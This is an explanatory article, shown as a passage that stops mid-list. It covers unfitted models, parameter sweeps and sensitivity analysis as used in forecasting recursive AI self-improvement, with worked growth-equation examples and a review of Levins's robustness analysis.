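# Simple Unfitted Models and Parameter Sweeps in AI Forecasting

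## What unfitted models and parameter sweeps are

An unfitted model is a set of equations in which the modeller has guessed some or all of the numbers that drive the result, because no data determines them. Analysts usually study such a model with a parameter sweep, in which they run it many times, vary the guessed numbers across stated ranges, and check which results hold. Researchers in climate policy and flood protection also use this method. In AI forecasting, most recent work concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

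### Models, parameters and fitting

A variable is a quantity that changes as a model runs, such as the number of animals in a population. A parameter is a number that the modeller sets beforehand, such as the population's net birth rate. The model form is the set of variables and the equations that connect them, without the parameter values. For example, "the population grows in proportion to its size" describes the form, and "by 3% a year" sets a parameter.

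Fitting a parameter means choosing the value that brings the model's output closest to recorded observations. An ecologist with twenty years of animal counts can try many birth rates and keep the one whose curve is closest to the counts. This also tests the equation a little, because if no birth rate produces a curve near the counts, the ecologist knows something is wrong with the equation. A modeller without counts can draw a curve for any birth rate but can't check the equation this way.

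Most AI forecasting models fall between these two cases. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI-assisted AI research and is unusually open about where each number came from. One parameter sets the pace of research without feedback from AI. Burtsev takes it from expert surveys, in which a panel of 205 experts gave 2050 as the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad competence across many kinds of task. That is 24 years after 2026, so the pace is 1/24 per year. A second parameter is the delay before an improvement in AI feeds back into research, which Burtsev set at half a year because that seemed plausible. Three more describe how strongly better AI raises research productivity, how fast further progress gets harder, and how quickly the development process learns to absorb AI's work. No direct measurement constrains these three,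 and Burtsev picked values that would produce visibly different futures. Even the survey-based number rests on opinions about the future, which are much weaker evidence than a record of the past.

Guesses can also come from conversation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes a parameter for the distance between today's AI efficiency and its ultimate limits. To estimate it, one author interviewed various people about possible improvements, asked how large they guessed the gains would be, and had others review the results. Some parameters are better measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists existing estimates for its model's inputs. It includes several for the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing power it takes each year to train a system to a given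 level), ranging from 1.5x a year for the main training stage of small models to 10x a year for the whole process. It reports no data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI models as researchers. "Fitted" and "unfitted" therefore describe single parameters better than whole models, and it is important to check whether the result depends heavily on the guessed ones.

### The common example

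Suppose that AI systems do all the research that improves AI. Better AI then means more research, which pushes towards acceleration. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain costs more work, which pushes the other way. One number can express which of the two wins. Write A for the capability or efficiency of AI, and dA/dt for the rate at which A rises. Then:

dA/dt = kA^p

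Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as the form that economists typically use. Both k and p are parameters, and p, the growth exponent, decides the kind of growth. When p is exactly 1, A improves in proportion to its level, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. When p is below 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The rule is that every doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it, so a first doubling of one year leads to these sequences:

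| p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | ever slower |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | one year each |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | all over by year 3.4 |

The last row shows a finite-time singularity, in which A doubles infinitely many times within 3.4 years and becomes infinite at the end of that period. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. The usual interpretation is that such an equation might describe a period of very fast progress well but would stop matching reality some time before the singularity.

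Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge because it requires the exponent p to be exactly 1. In the appendix to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an exponent of 0.999 gives growth like time raised to the thousandth power, with no singularity, while an exponent of 1.001 gives a singularity. These labels describe the very long run, though. At 0.999, the doubling time would lengthen by only about 7% over a hundred doublings, so an observer couldn't tell the curve from an exponential.

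The other parameter, k, affects only speed, so doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast. With A starting at 1 and p at 1.5, the singularity arrives at time 2/k, which is four years if k is 0.5 and two if k is 1. For any positive k, a singularity occurs only if p is above 1. Burtsev finds the same division between speed and outcome in a more elaborate model. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 1/r years and superintelligence (AI far beyond the AGI threshold) after 4/r years, where r is the baseline pace of research. But r doesn't affect whether progress becomes self-amplifying, which depends on how the strength of the feedback compares with the rate at which progress gets harder. In that model, more money or more researchers can speed progress up without changing whether it is self-amplifying.

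The exponent p has parts of its own. In a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the output of research depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the level that technology has already reached:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated effort when many people work at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI supplies all the researchers, their effective number is the available computing power multiplied by AI's efficiency, A. Ord shows that substituting this for L and holding computing power constant gives back dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes when λ is larger than β.

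The ratio λ/β is known as returns to research, usually written r, and is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Ord uses r for the growth exponent itself, and Burtsev uses it for the pace of research.) Returns to research are above 1 exactly when the growth exponent p is above 1. The following values are illustrative, meaning they are chosen to show how the model behaves and are not claimed to be true. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then p is 1.2 and returns to research are 1.5, so growth is explosive. If β is 0.9 instead, meaning ideas get harder to find more quickly, p falls to 0.7 and returns fall to about 0.67, so growth slows down.

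### Structural conclusions and artefacts

A structural conclusion is a result that holds across the whole swept range, or that reverses at a boundary the analyst can state. In the equation, for example, growth accelerates when p is above 1 and slows when p is below 1, whatever the value of k. This is useful even to someone who doesn't know the value of p, because it identifies p as the number worth finding out.

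A parameter artefact is a result that appears only because the modeller chose particular parameter values, such as the singularity after 3.4 years. If p is 1.1 and the first doubling still takes a year, the singularity comes after about 15 years, and if p is 0.9 it never comes. A parameter sweep reveals this kind of artefact almost immediately.

Form artefacts are harder to detect because they persist at every parameter value and disappear only when the modeller changes the equation. However widely k and p are swept, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this apparently structural conclusion comes from raising A to a power. If A log A replaces A^p, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which still outruns every exponential. But the time needed to climb through all the levels of A adds up to infinity, so there is no singularity. The singularity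 also disappears if improvements arrive in separate rounds of fixed length. No value of p turns A^p into A log A, so a sweep of p could not have revealed this.

The same division appears outside AI under other names. *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* (Doss-Gollin, 2026), a lecture on decisions under uncertainty, uses "parametric uncertainty" for cases where analysts know the equations but not the exact numbers, and "structural uncertainty" for cases where they disagree about the equations. These terms are slightly confusing, because a structural conclusion can be solid within one equation and still face structural uncertainty about whether that equation is right. "Deep uncertainty" refers to cases where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs.

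### Why AI forecasters use such models

The simplest reason for leaving a model unfitted is that there is no data to fit it to. For example, there is no record of AI systems running AI research from end to end. Doss-Gollin relies on a distinction Steven Bankes drew in 1993 between consolidative and exploratory modelling. Consolidative modelling combines everything known into one best model and uses it to predict, as with the tides. Exploratory modelling treats each run as an experiment on one set of assumptions. The choice between them depends on whether anyone can check the model against data over the period that matters, which is usually impossible for questions that span decades.

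Existing data on AI progress does not isolate the parameters that modellers need. Burtsev points out that it shows substantial progress but does not separately identify the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research. The simple equation has the same problem, because over a few years a large k with a low p can look much like a small k with a high p.

Equations also expose assumptions that prose can hide. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that it might not, if ideas become harder to find or if the loop of machines improving machines runs short of some other input. They express the condition as an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that follows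 from a 1% rise in the level of technology. Below 1, progress fizzles out; at 1, it is exponential; and above 1, it accelerates without outside help. In dA/dt = kA^p, that elasticity is p. Good's argument establishes that a loop could exist but doesn't address p, so justifying "unquestionably" requires defending a value of p above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also allow the elasticity to change as AI advances, so a value above 1 today doesn't guarantee one later.

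### Conditional claims and probability forecasts

A sweep yields statements of the form "if the parameters have these values, the model gives this result". Burtsev ran a model with four strengths of AI feedback and kept everything else fixed. The gap between AGI and superintelligence was about 53 years, 12 years, 2.7 years and less than half a year, compared with 72 years for no feedback. Burtsev calls such results "conditional demonstrations and not probabilistic forecasts", and does not say which of the four strengths is most likely.

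The share of runs that explode depends on the range of p the analyst chooses, so treating it as a probability is a mistake. If the analyst spreads p evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, half of the runs explode. Raising the upper limit to 2.5 increases the share to three quarters, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about AI.

A probability forecast also needs a judgement of how likely each combination of values is. In a Monte Carlo forecast, the analyst gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, draws values at random, runs the model on each draw and counts the outcomes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a forecast of this general kind. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, built an 8-parameter model as a simpler counterpart to one with 33, and its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research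 and development is late 2032. This is a bolder kind of claim than Burtsev's, and any errors in the model's assumptions carry over into it. The 33-parameter original, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models had. A significant part of the shift came from the group expecting AI to speed up research less before that point.

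GATE is a model of the economic effects of AI automation. Epoch AI, the research group that documents it, considers it suitable for deriving "stylized facts", meaning broad qualitative patterns, but considers its quantitative predictions much less reliable.

People who build and read these models disagree about what the models should be used for. Some think an unfitted model is useful for showing which mechanisms matter but should not be used to predict dates. Analysts of deep uncertainty want to use sweeps to find policies that perform acceptably across many possible futures. Many forecasters reply that a guess is still a belief, so modellers should put probabilities on their guessed parameters and publish the resulting forecast. Critics think that equations full of guesses make opinions look more precise than they are and should not guide forecasts or decisions.

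## How a sweep is designed and read

Analysts follow roughly the same steps whatever the purpose of a sweep. They state a claim that a run can confirm or refute, and rescale the equations to remove parameters that only change the units. Then they choose a range for each remaining parameter, sample values from those ranges, and run the model. Finally, they find and report the boundary where the claim changes from true to false. The equation dA/dt = kA^p has an exact solution, so each step can be checked against it.

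### Stating the claim

"AI progress could explode" is too vague for a sweep, because nobody could look at a single run and tell whether it agreed. "A becomes infinite at a finite time" will do. Ord gives a general way to find that time. If A grows at the rate f(A), the small step from A to A + dA takes dA/f(A) years, so the whole climb takes the sum of those times over every level from the start to infinity. With f(A) = kA^p and A = 1 at the start, the sum for p above 1 comes to:

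t* = 1/(k(p−1))

For p at or below 1 the sum is infinite, so there is no singularity. If k is 0.5 a year, which means that A starts out growing at a rate of 50% a year, the blow-up times are:

| p | Blow-up time |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | never |
| 1 | never |
| 1.1 | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 4 years |
| 2 | 2 years |

The threshold at p = 1 comes from the form of the model, while all the dates come from the chosen parameter values. The dates are much more sensitive to p when it is close to 1. Raising p from 1.1 to 1.2 brings the singularity forward by ten years, while raising it from 1.9 to 2 brings it forward by less than three months. The dates also depend on what the analyst holds fixed. With the first doubling fixed at one year, p = 1.1 gave a singularity after about 15 years. With k fixed at 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.34 years and the singularity comes after 20 years.

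Most models have no exact solution, and a computer can't run one to infinity, so the analyst needs a practical test for labelling each run. A careless test can create a false boundary. Suppose a run counts as explosive if A grows a millionfold within 100 years. With k at 0.5, exponential growth (p = 1) passes that test in 28 years, and even growth with p = 0.9 passes in about 60. The test puts the boundary at about p = 0.84, when it should be at p = 1. With k at 0.25, the boundary moves to about 0.92, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that k helps decide whether growth explodes. Testing whether the second doubling is shorter than the first avoids this problem, because the result changes at exactly p = 1 for every k. Doss-Gollin teaches the same lesson in a class exercise on Dutch dikes, where students search runs for the conditions in which a flood policy fails and find that changing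 the definition of failure changes which uncertainties matter.

### Rescaling the equations

Some parameters do no more than set the units. To remove them from the example, measure capability as a multiple of its starting level, a = A/A₀, and measure time as s = kA₀^(p−1) × t. The equation becomes:

da/ds = a^p

The equation no longer contains k or the starting level A₀, so only p is left to sweep. The singularity comes at s = 1/(p−1), and dividing by kA₀^(p−1) converts this to years. The number of parameters falls further in Jones's growth model with AI doing the research, which has five numbers to guess: the productivity of a researcher, the amount of computing power, λ, β and the starting level. If computing power stays constant, these five affect the shape of the curve only through p.

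Rescaling also shows which quantities matter only as ratios. In Burtsev's model, the shape of the trajectory depends only on the half-year feedback delay divided by the 24-year baseline timescale, which is about 0.02. Doubling both would give the same curve at half the speed.

Some values on a rescaled axis are real assumptions rather than choices of units. Burtsev sets today's capability at 0 and the effective limit of the current research paradigm at 1, which only fixes the coordinates. Placing AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 is a real assumption, and Burtsev calls those values illustrative. Without feedback, the time needed to reach level x is proportional to x/(1−x), so superintelligence takes four times as long as AGI in that model. If superintelligence were placed at 0.9, it would take nine times as long as AGI, or 216 years instead of 96.

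Changing how A is measured can also change the exponent p. An analyst who tracks B = A² instead of A gets an equation of the same form, but with an exponent of 1.1 instead of 1.2. The threshold at 1 stays the same, and so does the date, because k doubles and offsets the lower exponent. A value of p therefore means little until the analyst says what A measures. Taking the logarithm of A changes the form of the growth. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, so whether growth is "exponential" depends partly on the scale. Singularities remain, because when a quantity grows without bound, its logarithm does too.

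Ord shows that any two measures agree about singularities as long as neither can grow without bound unless the other does. Reliability breaks this condition, because when the average time between an AI system's mistakes goes to infinity, the percentage of tasks it gets right only reaches 100%.

### Choosing ranges

Each range needs a stated reason. The growth model gives an upper limit for p. Since λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, p = 1 + λ − β must stay below 2, so an analyst who sweeps p up to 3 needs an argument from outside that model. The range should also extend well past any value where the analyst suspects the outcome changes. In a sweep of p from 1.1 to 2, every run ends in a singularity, but this looks structural only because the sweep excludes the values of p that don't produce one.

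*The Exploratory Modeling Workbench* (Kwakkel, 2017), an introduction to open-source software for running sweeps, has a table listing the range and default value of every uncertain parameter in a standard test case about managing a lake. One parameter runs from 2 to 4.5 with a default of 2, and another runs from 0.1 to 0.45 with a default of 0.42. Both defaults are at or near an end of their range, and readers can see from the table that small changes around them would cover very little of either range.

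Analysts also have reasons to bias their input ranges. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) describe a cost-benefit study whose honest result would run from large losses to large gains, which clients rarely want to hear. Narrowing the input ranges gives a more definite answer, while widening them can make an unwelcome result look uncertain. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking for both when a model informs policy.

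A sweep can also include rival equations. Kwakkel explains that the analyst can add a parameter whose values are labels, so that 1 selects kA^p, for example, and 2 selects kA log A. The sweep still covers only the equations that somebody thought to include.

### Sampling designs

The most thorough design is the full grid, which runs the model on every combination of chosen values. Ten values for each of six parameters requires a million runs. At one second per run, that takes nearly twelve days, and adding a seventh parameter with ten values would take nearly four months. Doss-Gollin describes a sweep of a climate and economy model that used 5.2 million scenarios to cover 24 uncertain parameters and the growth rate of emissions cuts. A grid with only two values for each of the 24 parameters would have needed 16.8 million scenarios.

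A Latin hypercube is much cheaper. The analyst decides on a number of runs, divides each parameter's range into that many equal slices, and uses each slice exactly once, pairing the slices at random across parameters. A thousand runs then try a thousand different values of every parameter, whereas the million-run grid tries only ten. Here is a five-run version of the example, with p from 0.5 to 2, k from 0.1 to 1.1, and the midpoint of each slice as the value:

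| Run | p | k | Blow-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.8 | never |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.2 | never |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.4 | 4.5 years |
| 5 | 1.85 | 0.6 | 2.0 years |

Sorting the runs by p separates those with a singularity from those without, and the change occurs somewhere between p = 0.95 and p = 1.25. Sorting by k doesn't separate them, because the runs without a singularity have k values of 0.2 and 0.8, while the others have values of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The analyst can narrow the gap in p with new runs between 0.95 and 1.25, and halving it five times reduces it to less than 0.01.

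A Latin hypercube guarantees good coverage of each parameter separately, but not of their combinations. If something happens only when five parameters are all in the top fifth of their ranges, it happens in about 1/3,000 of the space, and a thousand runs will probably miss it.

In *Exploratory Analysis*, which deals with military simulations, Davis also recommends fractional factorial designs. The analyst runs a small, structured selection of cases from the grid, uses the results to identify the variables that matter, and builds the next round of runs around them. Davis is responding to a habit of varying a few inputs while treating other guesses, such as how much warning there would be of a future war, as known.

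### What one-at-a-time sweeps miss

The common design that needs the fewest runs changes one parameter at a time. The analyst runs the model with every parameter at a baseline value, then runs it with one parameter at the bottom and then the top of its range, resets that parameter, and repeats this for the next. Six parameters need only 13 runs. Any change from the baseline output must come from the parameter that was changed, so the results are easy to explain.

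Varying one input at a time can also miss the effect of every input. Suppose Y = X₁ × X₂, with both inputs running from −1 to 1 and a baseline of zero. Moving either input while the other stays at zero gives Y = 0 in all five runs, so the analyst concludes that neither input matters. But Y is 1 when both inputs are 1, and −1 when one is 1 and the other is −1. Each input affects Y only when the other is not zero, and this design never moves both at once.

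The same thing can happen with the growth exponent. Suppose, for illustration, that λ has a baseline of 0.5 and a range of 0.2 to 0.8, and β has a baseline of 0.9 and a range of 0.6 to 1.2. At the baseline, p is 0.6. Raising λ to 0.8 or lowering β to 0.6 gives p = 0.9, so growth is not explosive in any run that changes only one parameter. Making both changes gives p = 1.2, which is explosive. Growth is explosive in about one eighteenth of the rectangle formed by the two ranges, but a one-at-a-time sweep would show no explosive growth.

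The problem grows with the number of parameters, as Saltelli and Annoni (2010) prove geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If the parameter ranges form a cube with the baseline at its centre, runs that move one parameter at a time reach the middle of each face but never go near a corner, so they all stay inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 79% of the space with two parameters (when it is a circle), 52% with three, 16% with five, and about 0.25% with ten. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, repeats the ten-parameter figure and calls it a "very generous upper bound", because the runs form only a thin cross inside the ball.

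The 0.25% is easy to misread, since no finite number of runs fills any volume at all. What it means is that of a thousand points scattered at random through the ten-dimensional cube, only two or three would land in the ball. Nearly all combinations of ten parameters are ones in which several are far from the baseline together. If the model is linear this does no harm, because each parameter then has the same effect wherever the others are. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could identify fewer than one model in ten as definitely linear. Even so, 34% of the papers used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, against 41% that moved parameters together. (The rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis.)

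They think ignorance of statistics explains only part of this. Modellers also trust their baseline and don't like to stray far from it, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. That risk is a reason to vary them together, because the crashes often expose mistakes in the code.

### Sobol indices

After a sweep that varies all the parameters at once, the analyst has to work out which ones changed the output. Sobol indices are a way to do this by dividing up the output's variance, the usual measure of spread. Each parameter gets a first-order index and a total index.

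First-order index: S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Total index: T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X_i]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is held at one value and the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot as X_i changes, X_i has a large effect by itself, and S_i is the share of the output's variance due to that effect. The total index is 1 minus the share of the variance that all the other inputs explain without X_i, so it includes X_i's own effect and every interaction X_i takes part in.

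Suppose Y = X₁ × X₂, where the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so the variance of Y is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If X₁ is held at any value, the average of Y is that value times the average of X₂, which is 0. The first-order index of X₁ is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is that of X₂. The total index of X₁ is 1 minus the share of the variance that the other inputs explain without it. X₂ is the only other input and explains none of the variance on its own, so the total index of X₁ is 1 − 0 = 1. The total index of X₂ is also 1. The totals add up to 2 because each one counts the whole interaction between the inputs.

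The indices depend on both the model and the input ranges. If both inputs run from 0 to 1 in the same equation, the first-order index rises to 3/7 and the total index falls to 4/7, because a larger X₁ now raises Y on average. Changing how likely the values are within a range also changes the indices.

*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) cautions against ranking parameters by first-order indices alone when those indices sum to well below 1. Its example is a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each element may matter little by itself while the compounds that contain both matter a great deal. A gap between a parameter's first-order and total indices also indicates this kind of interaction.

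*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) makes clear that only the total index can justify ignoring a parameter. Sobol′ also proves a limit on the error this causes. If an analyst fixes a parameter with a total index of 0.01 at a value picked at random from its range, the resulting mean squared error has at least an even chance of being below 3% of the output's variance.

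To estimate the total index of X_i, analysts run the model at a random point, replace only X_i with a new random value, run it again, and square the difference between the outputs. The index is half the average of many such squares, divided by the variance of Y. Each pair of runs is a one-at-a-time test, but the starting point changes between pairs, so the method picks up interactions that a fixed baseline misses. With a thousand starting points, a standard scheme takes 8,000 runs to estimate both indices for all six parameters. When each run is slow, analysts often fit an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model, and compute the indices from that. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) does this for a model of material strength, with an emulator built from 1,000 runs.

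In the blow-up example, the date t* has no Sobol indices if p can be anything from just above 1 upwards. Values of p close to 1 give arbitrarily late dates, so t* has no finite average or variance, and the indices need a finite variance. The reciprocal of t*, k(p−1), has a finite variance and is negative where no singularity occurs. If k is uniform from 0.25 to 0.75 and p from 0.5 to 1.5, p has a first-order index of about 0.92 and a total index of 1, while k has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of about 0.08. This fits the algebra, in which k sets only the speed. If the output is whether a singularity occurs, both indices are 1 for p and 0 for k.

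### Phase maps and the boundary

A phase map is a chart with one parameter on each axis and a colour or shade at each point for the outcome. Boundaries are the lines where the outcome changes, and their direction shows which parameters determine it. For dA/dt = kA^p, with k on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis, the boundary is a horizontal line at p = 1, so changing k alone never changes the outcome. With λ and β as the axes, the boundary is the diagonal λ = β, so whether a change in one parameter changes the outcome depends on the value of the other.

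The same map of k and p also shows dates, as contour lines. The ten-year line joins all the points where k(p−1) = 0.1, including k = 0.5 with p = 1.2, k = 1 with p = 1.1, and k = 0.1 with p = 2. Because this line slopes, any claim about a ten-year date depends on both parameters.

Burtsev draws two such maps for the recursive reproduction number, which is the strength of AI's feedback into research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. The number rises and falls as AI advances, so the maps show its peak. The first map plots feedback strength against an exponent for how fast research gets harder. Burtsev's formula implies that the boundary, where the peak equals 1, is a straight line on which feedback strength is about 1.42 times the exponent. Burtsev sets the exponent at 2, which puts the boundary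 at a feedback strength of about 2.84. The four scenarios use strengths of 0.5, 3, 6 and 15, which give peaks of roughly 0.2, 1.06, 2.1 and 5.3.

The second scenario only just becomes self-amplifying, as the other map shows. That map varies how steeply the development process's ability to absorb AI's work rises with capability. Burtsev chose a steepness of 10. With a feedback strength of 3 and an exponent of 2, the same formula puts the boundary at about 8, so with a guess one fifth lower, this scenario would never become self-amplifying. The scenarios with strengths of 6 and 15 become self-amplifying at any steepness, because their peaks stay above 1.

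A map like this shows only whether a run enters the self-amplifying region at some point, not how long it stays there or how much progress it makes while inside. The weakest scenario never enters the region, yet its feedback still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22 years. The second scenario enters the region but leaves well before AGI, so no obvious takeoff follows. The size of a region on the map is not a probability. A two-dimensional map also varies only two parameters, so the reader needs to know the values at which the others are fixed. When there are many parameters, the total Sobol indices are a sensible guide to which two to plot.

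The report of a sweep should therefore give the boundary along with the equation, the test used to label the runs, the ranges, and whatever was held fixed. The example could be reported as "With dA/dt = kA^p and constant k, A becomes infinite at a finite time whenever p is above 1, for any positive k and any positive starting level." If the analyst also gives a date, the same sentence should include the values of k and p.

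## The view that unfitted models show which mechanisms matter

Some modellers use unfitted models only to find out which assumptions produce a result, and don't expect reliable dates from them. The best-known defence of this approach comes from ecology.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, wrote that a faithful model of interacting, evolving species might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if a computer could solve the equations, nobody could make sense of the resulting formula. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they can't maximise generality, realism and precision at once. He preferred to give up precision, so he often assumed only that a function rises or falls, or curves one way or the other. He predicted inequalities,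 such as a difference between tropical and temperate species, instead of exact quantities.

### Results that several false models share

Even a flexible model contains false assumptions, so a modeller needs to know whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models of the same problem, with different simplifications but a common biological assumption. If the models all led to similar results, he called what they shared a robust theorem.

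His example is the proposition that species evolve broad niches in uncertain environments. Growth rates multiply across generations but average across a varied landscape. Suppose a specialist species doubles in a wet year and shrinks to 40% of its numbers in a dry one, while a generalist grows by 10% in either. After one wet year and one dry year, the specialist has 80% of its starting numbers and the generalist has 121%. But if every animal spends half of each year on wet land and half on dry, the specialist grows by 20% a year, outgrowing the generalist.

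Levins reached this conclusion with three models. One has two distinct environments, and another has a continuous range of them. Both show only which population would do best. The rules of inheritance might stop a species from reaching that optimum, so he added a third model, of a single gene with two variants.

Levins also described a result that fails. In the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, x is a population, r is its intrinsic growth rate, and K is the number of animals that the environment can support. When K fluctuates, a higher r gives a smaller average population. The biologist Egbert Leigh found the same result in a system of many predators and prey that has no K. The two models are quite different, but their agreement is no guide to nature because they share an accidental feature. In both, a high r speeds up the crash of an overlarge population as well as the recovery of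 a small one, though r was not meant to describe crashes. Levins noted that adding a term −hx for animals killed by outside predators can reverse the result. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − h/r), which rises with r.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg turned robustness analysis into a procedure in 2006. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) summarises it in four steps. The modeller checks whether a set of models has a common result, looks for the structure they share, states a theorem that connects the two, and then varies the parameter values to see whether the connection holds. A parameter sweep is only the last step, although Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen point out that many disciplines also call changing parameter settings "robustness analysis".

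A standard example in this literature is the Volterra principle, which concerns a predator and its prey:

dx/dt = bx − cxy

dy/dt = −my + exy

Here x is the number of prey, y is the number of predators, b is the prey's growth rate and m is the predators' death rate. The constant c sets how much predation harms the prey, and e sets how much it feeds the predators. The populations cycle around a balance point of m/e prey and b/c predators. A pesticide that kills both species at rate q lowers b to b − q and raises m to m + q, so the new balance point has more prey and fewer predators.

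The original equations include the false assumption that prey can't hide. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* recounts that later modellers let the prey take cover and derived the same result. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether prey can hide, which makes it more likely that it comes from the core assumption that predators benefit at the prey's expense.

### Whether agreement among false models is evidence

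Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models need not be evidence about the world. If one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But modellers usually know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true. A shared result may then reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world" (quoted by Kuorikoski and colleagues). For example, every model in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population has an infinite population, because chance would also affect a finite one. The agreement among these models doesn't show that real populations are infinite.

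Orzack and Sober also argued that data haven't tested a result if two competing models both imply it and the models' supporters would go on believing it even if the data had come out differently.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most scientific models are partly true and partly false, so sorting whole models into true and false is a mistake. Related models can share a core, C, and differ in their convenient extras, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result both with V₁ and with V₂, then C implies it whenever at least one of those extras holds. If the extras cover every admissible possibility, C alone implies the result. If they don't, a wider set of extras still justifies more confidence. The purpose of the method is to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Levins denied that it could reach truth without observation, which scientists use to choose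 the core and plausible extras and to test the predictions.

Kuorikoski and colleagues defended a similar position for economics and made it more exact by sorting assumptions according to their job:

- Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism that the modeller believes is at work.
- Galilean assumptions remove a real influence in order to isolate that mechanism, as when a physicist ignores air resistance.
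- Tractability assumptions are there only because nobody could do the mathematics without them.

A result that depends on a tractability assumption is suspect, while one that depends on a Galilean assumption may point to a real cause that the modeller left out.

Paul Krugman's 1991 model explains why industry clusters in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fraction of every shipment melts in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists used linear transport costs instead, changed the formula for consumers' preferences, and still found that industry clusters when transport is cheap, economies of scale are large and firms have market power. When other economists added a cost for transporting farm goods, the pattern sometimes changed. Kuorikoski and colleagues treat this as the discovery of a neglected cause, because transporting farm goods costs money in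 reality.

They answer the infinite-population example in the same way. The infinite population is a mathematical convenience, and no biologist would present it as an effect of natural selection. But they concede that if the substantial assumptions had no empirical merit, robustness would have no value as evidence.

The remaining argument is mostly about independence, because alternative assumptions are a useful check only if they don't all introduce the same error. Kuorikoski and colleagues ask that the modeller have no positive reason to expect an error caused by one tractability assumption to recur with another. According to a later reply by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, the philosophers Odenbaugh and Alexandrova object that models are rarely independent in the way required and that robust theorems can't specify causal mechanisms. Harris, in *epistemic value of independent lies*,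 says the meaning of Levins's phrase is still disputed. According to Lehtinen, Harris also argues that the independence condition fails because the core appears in every derivation, so success with one set of additional assumptions gives a reason to expect success with the next.

The most recent objection that Lehtinen discusses comes from McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025), who argue that a derivation only brings out what the assumptions already implied, so a perfectly logical reasoner would learn nothing from it. Lehtinen replies that real modellers are not perfectly logical and start out unsure what their assumptions imply. But he accepts that robustness raises the modeller's confidence that the core produces a result without strengthening the support that direct data give to that result.

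An AI forecaster could use several models to show that acceleration follows from AI's feedback into research whichever curve the modeller chooses, but only observation can show how strong that feedback is. As Levins's logistic example shows, the forecaster also has to look for features that the agreeing models share by accident.

### Burtsev's threshold for self-amplifying research

Burtsev's preprint is a fair test of this approach, since he built its scenarios to compare mechanisms. He models the whole research system, including its human researchers, its computing power and the work of testing and releasing new models. Capability, x, measures how far the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Four quantities describe the loop:

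- Recursive gain, a, is the proportional rise in research productivity for each unit of extra capability, if nothing holds back AI's contribution.
- The transmitted fraction, χ (chi), is the share of that gain that gets through testing, training and release into the next system.
- Frontier hardness, σ (sigma), is the proportional fall in research productivity for each unit of extra capability, as the easier improvements run out.
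- The delay, τ (tau), is the time between an improvement in AI and its effect on research.

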